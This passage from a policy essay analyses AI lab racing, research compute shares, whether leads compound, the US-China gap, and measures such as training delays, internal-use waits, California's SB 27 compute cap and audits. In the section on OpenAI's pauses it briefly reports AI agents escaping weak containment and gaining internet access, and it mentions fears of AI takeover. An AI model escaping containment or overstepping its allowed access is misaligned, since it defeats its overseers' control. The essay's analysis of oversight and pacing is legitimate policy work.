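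The known reasons for these delays are mainly a government access process and security work. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group under the government process, but objected to making this the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users". The company also spent part of the summer tightening its security after the attack on Hugging Face. There is no good public evidence that a real lab has held back a finished model mainly to use it for research, as the fictional lab OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

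A delayed release can give a lab an advantage over its rivals whatever the reason for the delay. If safety tests or government checks delay a release by two months while staff keep using the model, the lab gets two months of better research tools that nobody else has. Stricter release rules could therefore increase the advantage of being first, unless they also covered use inside the lab. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is a small step toward restricting internal use.

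### What labs would have to publish

No published figure shows whether the leading labs are giving research a larger share of their compute in 2026. OpenAI could fill part of the gap by disclosing research's current share behind its hundredfold rise.

The most useful disclosure would be a quarterly breakdown of the chip-hours each lab uses for customers, final training runs, experiments and research agents. Chip-hours are better than dollars because accounting choices, such as OpenAI's decision to spread research costs over several years, can shift reported spending from one year to another. Each lab would also have to say where it counts free users, safety testing and chips that a partner such as Microsoft runs for it, and keep those definitions consistent.

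Anthropic's stock-market listing will make it somewhat easier to see how the company divides its compute between research and customers. American public companies report the cost of serving customers separately from research spending. But research spending combines chips with salaries, and at a lab that pays people partly in shares, the salaries can change with the share price. Anthropic would need to report its research compute separately from salaries.

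If the share of a lab's compute going to research rose, the lab might be giving researchers chips that customers were waiting for, or chips that customers no longer wanted. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much paid work the lab had refused or delayed in the same quarter. A rise in the research share while paying customers were waiting would be strong evidence of a race.

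## Whether a lead in AI research grows or is copied

A lab that takes chips away from its customers to speed up research is betting that the resulting lead will last. If rivals copy each advance within weeks, they benefit from the research without giving up chips of their own. If each advance brings the next one sooner and rivals can't copy it, even a small head start could become permanent. The case for putting the race ahead of almost everything else depends on the lead continuing to grow.

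### Months and capability

A lead can be measured in months, as how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or in capability, as how much more the leader's models can do. When progress speeds up, a lead that stays the same in months grows in capability.

METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. By November 2026, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a lab two months ahead has a time horizon about 1.5 times as long as its rival's (2 to the power 2/3.6). If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same two-month lead would make it about 2.2 times as long. The follower would still pass every milestone two months after the leader, but its best model would have less than half the leader's time horizon.

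A leader's advantage in capability can grow even as its lead in months shrinks. If the follower cut its delay to a month and a half while the doubling time halved, the leader's capability would still rise from 1.5 to about 1.8 times the follower's. That ratio matters more to a government worried about hackers, while a lab deciding how long it can safely pause needs to know its lead in months.

A lead in months can also be measured in two ways, as the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* One is how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability, and the other is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two figures match only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier when it came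 out in July 2026. But Chinese models were improving more slowly, and on their trend they would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, eleven months after its April 2026 launch. Trends for the two fastest Chinese labs gave just under nine months. A lab that wants to pause needs the forward-looking figure, although it is a forecast.

### What feeds a lead and what drains it

Better research agents are the main reason to expect leads to grow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls them a wildcard, because a leading lab can run more copies of a better model on its own research, and so pull ahead even if its rivals add chips as fast as it does. Revenue also helps, because it pays for chips and researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Lambert's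 *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects) adds that a lab with many users may be able to train its models directly on their feedback.

Rivals can catch up without stealing anything by reading published methods, hiring the leader's staff or working out the idea themselves, which is easier once they know that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first such model, some with several times less training compute. But Epoch AI points out that ideas and staff also flow from followers to leaders, so these flows favour followers less than one might think. Even a follower that learned everything on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

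Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, favours the follower. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97%. But a distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on a harder science benchmark, against R1's 72%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The leader can limit distillation by keeping its best models private.

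A simple model shows when copying wins. Let *G* be the gap in index points. Each month the leader gains *h* extra points because it has more chips and staff, and a further *fG* because its better models speed up its research. The follower closes a fraction *r* of the gap by copying. The gap then changes each month by

*h* + (*f* − *r*)*G*

If *r* is larger than *f*, the gap settles at *h*/(*r* − *f*). With *h* at 0.8 and *r* at 10%, that is eight points with no feedback and sixteen with *f* at 5%. If *f* is larger than *r*, the lead compounds.

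Nobody has measured *f* or *r*, but a rough guess is possible. The earlier estimates of AI's help imply that research effort rises 4–9% per index point. The frontier has recently gained about two points a month. If half of that gain comes from better algorithms, and algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, *f* is 4–9% a month. A rival that copies half of any advance in seven months has an *r* of just under 10% a month. The two rates are uncomfortably close. The estimate of *f* is probably too high for now, because a lab that sells its best model also sells it to researchers elsewhere. The estimate would be more realistic if labs kept their best models to themselves.

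### When a follower gives up

Economists have studied a similar problem in patent races, where firms spend money on research and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can sometimes end the race at once, which economists call preemption. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and research costs 8 a month. The leader needs nine more months and the follower ten, and the leader can match any attempt to go faster. The follower would spend 8 every month and still lose, so it gives up on the first day. The leader spends 72 to win the 100 and no longer has any reason to hurry.

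Preemption fails if the follower has a real chance of leapfrogging the leader. This can happen when research advances by unpredictable breakthroughs, or when a firm can't see how far its rival has got. If the prize is worth 100, luck gives the follower a 40% chance of winning it, and staying in the race costs 30, then staying is worth 10 on average. AI has had at least one such breakthrough, reasoning models. Labs with few chips may also be more willing to gamble on a risky design, because their training runs are much smaller and a failed one costs less.

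A leader may also have more reason than its rivals to spend on research. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) considered a monopolist that earns 100 alone but would earn 40 alongside a newcomer, which would also earn 40. The monopolist would pay up to 60 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay at most 40 to get in. Reinganum (1983) found that uncertainty can reverse this advantage, because a successful firm gains little by replacing its own product and may spend less than a rival. A frontier lab has less reason to hold back, since its new model is also better at AI research.

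The AI race differs from a patent race because the winner can't forbid others to build the same thing, and the runner-up can still make money. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios, for *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less. A lab several months behind can therefore earn revenue while it waits for a breakthrough, and a government may keep its labs going even when they can't support themselves. Followers therefore probably won't quit soon.

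So far, followers have mostly matched older leading models without taking the lead. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models took until July 2024 to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo, by which time OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4o. DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-4o that December. Epoch AI reports that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four.

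American labs often overtake each other. In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released flagship models within four weeks of each other, and their scores on Epoch's index differed by about four points, too little to rank them reliably. Google's model scored highest, but by July 2026, scaling01 ranked Google behind the leading Chinese labs on a different index. Such changes in position would be hard to explain if leads already compounded.

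### The gaps in 2026

Recent measurements mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison also gives a rough idea of the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI put the gap at an average of four months for the first part of 2026.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* report longer gaps in cybersecurity. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), also found a longer gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields.

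| Who measured it | What they compared | When | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, overall | May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, overall | May 2026 | 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and US models, overall | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
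| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's, which included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, but scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index.

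Some people think China has nearly closed its AI gap with the US. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* (Flanders-China) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence had put the shortfall in scores at 9% a month earlier. The state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

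Percentages like these can fall while a lead grows, because no score can exceed 100. If the leader scores 60 and the follower 50, the leader's odds of solving a problem are 1.5 times the follower's. If they improve to 98 and 95, the follower's shortfall drops from 17% to 3%, but the leader's odds are now about 2.6 times the follower's.

A few months can also make a large difference to a model's abilities. A week after Kimi K3 came out, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. When the testers asked for working attacks on a web browser's code, the American models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder connects this weakness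 with an accusation by Kratsios that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation would help most with the skills a follower could draw out of the leader's public model.

All these comparisons use the dates when companies announced or released their models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and Chinese labs presumably use their models early too. If American labs wait longer to release theirs, the real gap is wider than the table shows.

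### China's chips

Judging by its 2025 spending, Anthropic had more than ten times as much compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At 4.5 index points per doubling of training compute, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about 15 points behind. But Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by only eight points on average in early 2026. If the developers of those open models had a tenth of the leaders' training compute, they made up nearly half of the expected 15-point gap by copying, distilling or designing more efficient models.

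Chinese labs relied on distillation and on compute abroad, and both became harder to use in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic got better at preventing distillation, and on 19 November a new American rule began to require licences for Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced chips in data centres abroad. People familiar with the matter said in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Z.ai's next flagship was late partly because of the safeguards against distillation. The new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expected that losing all its overseas compute would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

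That delay would matter more than it first appears, because a lab falls further behind until its next release. A lab that is three months behind when it releases a model, and releases the next one six months later, is nine months behind just before the new release and six months behind on average. If it releases only once a year, the average rises to nine months, even if each new model is still three months behind on its first day. Other Chinese labs' models would fill some of the gaps between releases.

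Experts told Deccan Chronicle that the rule may also speed up China's own chip industry (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026). In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China would struggle to expand its chip production that fast. It was much less sure about the longer run. It lacked good data on labs' total compute, and smuggled and rented chips make any count unreliable. Aschenbrenner claims that China could make chips for two or three times the American cost, but cost is a poor guide to how many it can make in a given year, which is what matters in a short race.

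### Would a slower America hand China the lead?

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap between the countries would be if American labs slowed down. Part of China's progress is homegrown. The rest comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, spying, returning researchers and the use of American models in research, and should slow down if American labs do. People who oppose a slowdown often start from the current gap in months and assume that China would close it at its present speed.

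How long China takes to catch up depends heavily on the size of that part. The table gives this time for an initial American lead of seven months, the average in Epoch AI's data.

| | American pace halves | American labs stop |
|---|---|---|
| **China's pace stays the same** | 14 months | 7 months |
| **China's pace falls half as much as America's** | 28 months | 14 months |
| **China's pace falls as much as America's** | Never | Never |

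With a four-month lead, the times would be more than 40% shorter. American labs could gain the extra year that Amodei wants by working at half speed for two years. China would catch up after 14 months if it made all its own progress, but would still be slightly behind after two years if it got half of its progress from America.

Catching up is also easier than taking the lead. A follower can reach the frontier by copying, but to go further it has to find new ideas itself. American labs would still have their chips, and could speed up again if they saw China getting close. That would be a reasonable safeguard if leads don't compound, but a poor one if a Chinese lab could pull away after leading for a few months. It would also fail if the Chinese lab kept its best models secret, because American labs wouldn't see how close it was.

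Chinese labs can do a good deal on their own. Z.ai says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4, released in November, match models about three or four times its size. scaling01 ranks Kimi K3 alongside Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, a skill that is useful for AI research. However, Anthropic says that Chinese rivals are closing the gap through distillation, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic made this claim while arguing for tighter export controls, which would hurt its competitors. But if it is right, slowing down is less dangerous than the usual estimates of the gap in months imply.

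The claim that a slowdown would hand China the lead is therefore convincing for a long halt by the United States alone, but weak for a delay of several weeks or for a slowdown by a single American lab, which would mostly help other American labs. Whether two years at half speed would hand China the lead depends on how much of China's progress comes from America. The November restrictions will provide some evidence. If Chinese labs fall much further behind over the next year, they probably needed American chips and models, although it will be hard to tell which mattered more.

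### How compounding would look

If leads compound, the number of months separating labs whose chips and staff grow at similar rates should keep increasing. A lead of four months might become five, then seven, then ten. A growing gap in capability isn't enough to show compounding, because faster progress for everyone would widen that gap even if the follower stayed exactly four months behind. A wider gap between American and Chinese labs in 2027 won't be clear evidence either, since the Chinese labs may have lost access to chips.

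Up to the middle of 2026, there was little sign that leads in AI research compound. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven index points, in October 2025, and by four months, or eight points, in the first months of 2026. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so the change could be noise. In a passage quoted by 4o4-ai, Lambert called it "surprising" that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had.

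But research agents may not have been good enough to make a difference until recently. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which is a reason to watch that lab in particular. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 index points a year and OpenAI about 14. If both trends continued, Anthropic's lead would grow by almost 11 points a year, more than the whole gap between open and closed models. But one model, Mythos Preview, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, Anthropic's rate falls to about 18, and on the Artificial Analysis index the two labs were improving at nearly the same pace.

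The best test would be to compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over the next year or two, because all three have plenty of chips and can afford good researchers. If a lead compounds, they should overtake each other less often. The gap between the models they use internally should also be wider than the gap between those they sell, since a private model helps only its owner. Outsiders can't yet measure the internal gap. Labs could help by publishing the date staff first used each model and its score at that time, which would tell rivals almost nothing about how to build it.

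## What slowing down costs and how it could be enforced

A lab that slows down gives up part of its lead, so whether it can do so without falling too far behind depends on how much progress it loses with each method. By December 2026, Anthropic had postponed a training run and limited its own use of new models, and OpenAI had twice paused work on its most capable models. California lawmakers had proposed capping the share of compute that goes to research. Each method slows a different part of the work, and the longest delay probably had the smallest effect.

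### Why six weeks can shrink to a few days

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) Amodei moved the start to January at the earliest, to give staff time to improve security and alignment. He considers a six-week delay long in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

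The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but the main reason for the small estimate is sound. The delay stops one job while the rest of the research continues. Staff and agents keep running experiments and use what they learn in the January run. They can also keep improving existing models.

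Anthropic mainly loses six weeks' use of a better research tool. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster (an invented figure). Anthropic would then lose 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of research. If the new model would make research 50% faster, the same delay would lose three weeks. Postponing a training run therefore slows research only slightly today, but would slow it more as AI did more of the research.

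The delay has other benefits that this calculation leaves out. No one can steal the model until it exists, and six weeks of security work may be worth much more before a dangerous model arrives than after. The delay also has a commercial cost, since customers may get the next product six weeks later. An evaluator inside the lab could easily check whether a run using a large share of its chips has started. The lab's easiest way around the rule would be to call the first weeks of the run a test.

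### Making researchers wait for new models

Anthropic's other measure is an internal-use delay. For 14 days after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use the model for safety and security but not for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set the delay at 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it.

In the AI Futures Project's model, waiting has a larger effect than the postponed run. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With waits of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, the first milestone would come about two months later and the second three and a half to five months later. These figures are all medians of very wide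 ranges, and those for the longer waits depend on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model.

A wait has more effect than a single postponement because it applies to every generation of models. A 14-day wait would limit a lab to 26 generations a year in which each model helps build the next, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four. The wait slows progress only slightly while generations take months, but much more once they take days.

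Häggström, who thinks 14 days is hopelessly short, allows for six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, but that overstates the delay because the lab keeps working with its older models in the meantime. The loss depends on how much better the new models are. If Anthropic's models improve steadily by 29 index points a year, a 14-day wait leaves its researchers about one point behind, and a 90-day wait about seven. If each point is worth 4–9% of research effort, the lab would lose 4–9% of that effort with a 14-day wait and between a quarter and a half with a 90-day wait.

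Anyone who agrees with Naam that better models barely speed up research should expect this measure to slow a lab very little, since its researchers could do almost as well with older models. The AI Futures Project makes this point in *How to pace the US frontier* and suggests a much longer wait of perhaps nine months. The public would also get each model before the lab's researchers did, reversing the usual order and making it harder for a lab to pull ahead in secret.

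A lab could dodge the rule by upgrading its models in many small steps, none of which counts as a significant advance. It could also let an outside company do the research. If the waiting period applied only to the developer's own staff, a start-up could pay to use the new model for AI research on the day of its release.

### California's research compute cap

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill combines a research compute cap with an internal-use delay. Both would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves blank the percentage for the cap and the number of days for the delay.

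Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, give the most detailed account of it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). The cap would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting both compute and pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could add other limits on the pace of progress or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

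How much a cap slows research depends on the elasticity of research to compute. Suppose a cap makes a lab cut its research compute by a third. With an elasticity of 0.5, research slows by 18%, because the square root of two-thirds is about 0.82. With an elasticity of 1, it slows by a third. The lower the elasticity, the more researchers can make up for the missing chips by choosing and interpreting their experiments better.

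The model in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) has an elasticity of 0.45, which would put the slowdown at 17%. Tadepalli also argues that a lab has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. When this extra compute is counted separately, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration METR saw at Anthropic, instead of 80%. If this is right, a cap would limit one of the main ways better AI speeds up research.

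Some models imply a larger effect. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI systems' time horizons, because training runs and experiments both depend on chips. That model assumes AI can't sustain an intelligence explosion through software alone, but people who want a cap worry that it could.

A cap on the *share* of compute a lab uses for research also works for only a limited time, because the lab's total compute keeps growing. If that total triples each year, as research compute roughly has, the lab soon has as many research chips as it had before the cap.

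| Cut in research compute | Slowdown if elasticity is 0.5 | Slowdown if elasticity is 1 | Time for growth to replace the lost chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 18% | 33% | 4 months |
| One half | 29% | 50% | 8 months |
| 70% (for example, from 50% of all compute to 15%) | 45% | 70% | 13 months |

The lab is still behind where it would have been without the cap, but by a roughly fixed number of months. This fits the estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement. To keep slowing research, regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage.

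A cap costs a lab less than a pause because the lab can still earn money from its chips. In the earlier formula, with the value of research (*R*) at 150, the best research share was 56%. Cutting that share by a third, to 37.5%, lowers the lab's total value by only about 1%. Capping it at 15% would lower total value by about 8%. These estimates hold only if customers want the extra capacity, which seems likely while labs are short of chips, and if rivals face the same cap. A lab that capped itself alone would also lose ground in the race.

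A cap on AI R&D compute takes effect immediately, whereas a deployment lag has most of its effect later, when new models would otherwise do most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find the two about equally good, with caps perhaps slightly better, and would combine them, as SB 27 does.

The bill currently has large gaps. Both rules exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms improve so quickly that Lifland and colleagues think a new model below this limit can probably already beat the larger models that are old enough to be allowed after a wait of several months. Researchers could use the smaller model instead. Fines can reach $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but that percentage is also blank. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, less than 1% of what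 OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

The bill may also come too late. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can fully automate AI research is May 2027, a month after the cap would start, and his colleagues' dates fall later that year. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that lawmakers will not begin work in earnest until 4 January. They will also have to weigh SB 27 against other bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes one that would put a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Congress might overrule all of them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal law that would block state rules on AI development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it.

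### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

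The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and neither stopped the whole company, so they probably delayed OpenAI's research by even less time. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in early August, it soon moved most of the freed chips to other models. A lab with plenty of other work can therefore tolerate a short pause, which slows overall progress much less than stopping all research would.

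Parrack (2026) suggests in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a steadier pace might lose no time overall, and might even be faster, if it avoided accidents like OpenAI's. Failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. Parrack's suggestion is plausible, but one lab's problems over one summer aren't enough to establish it. OpenAI's agents escaped because their containment was weak, and a slower lab might also have neglected containment.

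A pause that covered all research would be harsher but easy to define. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring labs to use their compute only for customers and leave any other chips idle. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide which research was allowed, because all of it would be banned. A lab could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and its staff could still look for ways to run existing models more cheaply.

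| Measure | What it slows | Cost to the lab | Ways round it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delayed training run** | One new model | A later product, little lost research | Calling the run a test, or improving old models instead | See whether the run has started |
| **Internal-use delay** | AI's help with research | Older research tools | Many small upgrades, or research by outside firms | Records of which models researchers use |
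| **Research compute cap** | All research | Slower progress, partly offset by sales | Mislabelled research, exempt models or outside firms | Records of every chip |
| **Temporary pause** | Whatever work it covers | Grows with every week | Moving chips to other research, or storing up data | See whether the banned jobs are running |

### Telling research from customer use

The cap needs the most checking of the four measures, because an inspector has to know what nearly every chip in the company is doing. Larsen and Dean propose that labs log each job with its user, model, type of chip and running time. AI tools and human staff would sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their made-up example, an unrestricted lab devotes 64% of its compute to research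 that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers, while a lab that is pacing itself devotes 19% to that research and 51% to customers.

A cap is harder to enforce when a job belongs in both categories. A lab might answer a customer's questions and later train on the answers. Or it might pay an outside company to run millions of coding problems through the lab's model and sell back the best solutions. The company would be logged as an ordinary customer, even though it was doing part of the lab's research. The AI Futures Project would stop this by banning capped labs from training on customers' data or buying data that AI generated elsewhere, but that would take away a useful source of feedback. Some business customers also pay for a service that keeps no transcripts, so an auditor couldn't see what the chips serving them had been doing.

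Safety research is just as hard to classify, since a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes a better product. The AI Futures Project suggests letting labs count work as safety research only if they publish the results and most of the code. A lab that used this allowance to improve its models would be funding research that its rivals got for free. However, labs might avoid testing safety methods on their real systems, to keep those systems' designs secret.

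In the full version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean estimate that strong auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if a lab was trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the lab's compute, a lab with a 15% cap could secretly devote 21% to research, which is 40% more than the rule allows. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would work about 18% faster than an honest rival, a real advantage but much smaller than it would gain without a cap.

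SB 27 makes cheating easier than this because it lets each developer choose how to count operations on different kinds of chips. A lab with several kinds could assign them in the way that made its research share look smallest. Developers would have to publish their figures every month, but independent audits wouldn't be compulsory until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap began. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues are roughly right about timing, the first compulsory audit would come after the period when the bill is meant to slow progress.

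### Evaluators inside the labs

The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants in every frontier lab could fill that gap. Someone with an employee's access could fairly easily check that a run had been postponed or a waiting period observed. A cap would need many more people. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to produce one estimate of how fast the lab was improving, without auditing every job on its chips.

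Evaluators also need the power to act on what they find, and a lab that hosts them voluntarily can send them away. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that a second California bill, AB 1, would write embedded evaluators into law. He endorses both AB 1 and SB 27, and expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form. AB 1 has no speed limit of its own, but its evaluators could make up for the weak inspection provisions behind SB 27's limit.

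The federal government has secured only voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that they accepted four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In a speech, the vice president praised the government's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

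Outside audits would still be useful, because they could train the people and build the habits that a binding limit needs. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, but until it does, a company that abandoned its audits would risk little more than embarrassment. The safeguards also don't limit how fast a lab may go.

Some people would rather regulate risk directly, by blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. Amodei's proposals include this. This approach could in principle slow labs only when slowing helps, but someone has to judge the danger, and labs will lobby that person. The AI Futures Project also worries that a government could use such judgements to punish a company it dislikes. A compute cap is cruder, but it sets the same limit for every lab, which makes favouritism easier to spot.

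### The antitrust problem

Labs could agree on a common pace without waiting for governments, but American competition law makes that risky. Agreements between rival companies to limit what they produce or how fast they improve it usually harm customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

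Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work needn't wait for one. They can both be right, because sharing a method for testing models is very different from agreeing to postpone products. Most experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

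Guidance might be enough for labs to share safety research and agree on what auditors should look for. A joint cap on research would probably need more, since competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. A cap imposed by law would avoid most of this difficulty, because each lab would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. A lab that slows down alone also faces little antitrust risk. Anthropic's proposal in June is harder to classify, because it said it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did. If rivals accepted that public offer, plaintiffs could present their acceptance as an agreement.

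### Who gains from a cap?

A percentage cap on research compute can favour large labs over small ones. Suppose one lab has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a smaller rival has 40 and uses three-quarters. The smaller lab does 60% as much research as the larger. Under a 20% cap they have 20 units and 8 for research, so the smaller lab does only 40% as much. It had partly made up for its size by giving up customers to do more research, and the cap prevents that. This may be why percentage caps are the part of SB 27 that worries Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, although OpenAI is not a small lab.

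Mowshowitz argues against the charge of favouritism that the bills restrict only frontier labs, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is true relative to start-ups, which the $1 billion threshold protects, but not relative to a second-rank lab just above it. Regulators could help such a lab by capping the number of chip-hours spent on research instead of the share of compute. Every lab that reached the cap would then have the same research compute, which the largest labs would oppose. Some unfairness may also be worth accepting, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, a clear leader can take more precautions than one with a close rival.

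Another objection is that research would move to companies or countries without a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) supports this objection. Barnett estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 improvements used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such work much. Many useful ideas evidently started on modest hardware that a start-up or a foreign university could also afford. But among the improvements that took significant compute, the amount needed doubled every year. And an idea that works on a small model still needs expensive trials before a frontier lab can rely on it.

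A rule can count all the compute used by or for a developer, wherever the chips are, so that the developer can't avoid it by moving a data centre to another state or country. It should also cover research that a lab buys from others. Lifland and colleagues worry that SB 27 doesn't do this well enough, because start-ups could do AI research with a frontier lab's models and the results might get back to the lab. No such rule would bind a Chinese lab, so the size of the American lead still limits what the United States can do alone.

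### What the United States and China would need to check

A limit that both countries accepted could last much longer, but each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Inspectors would have to confirm that each country's declared data centres were doing what it claimed, and find any large ones it hadn't declared.

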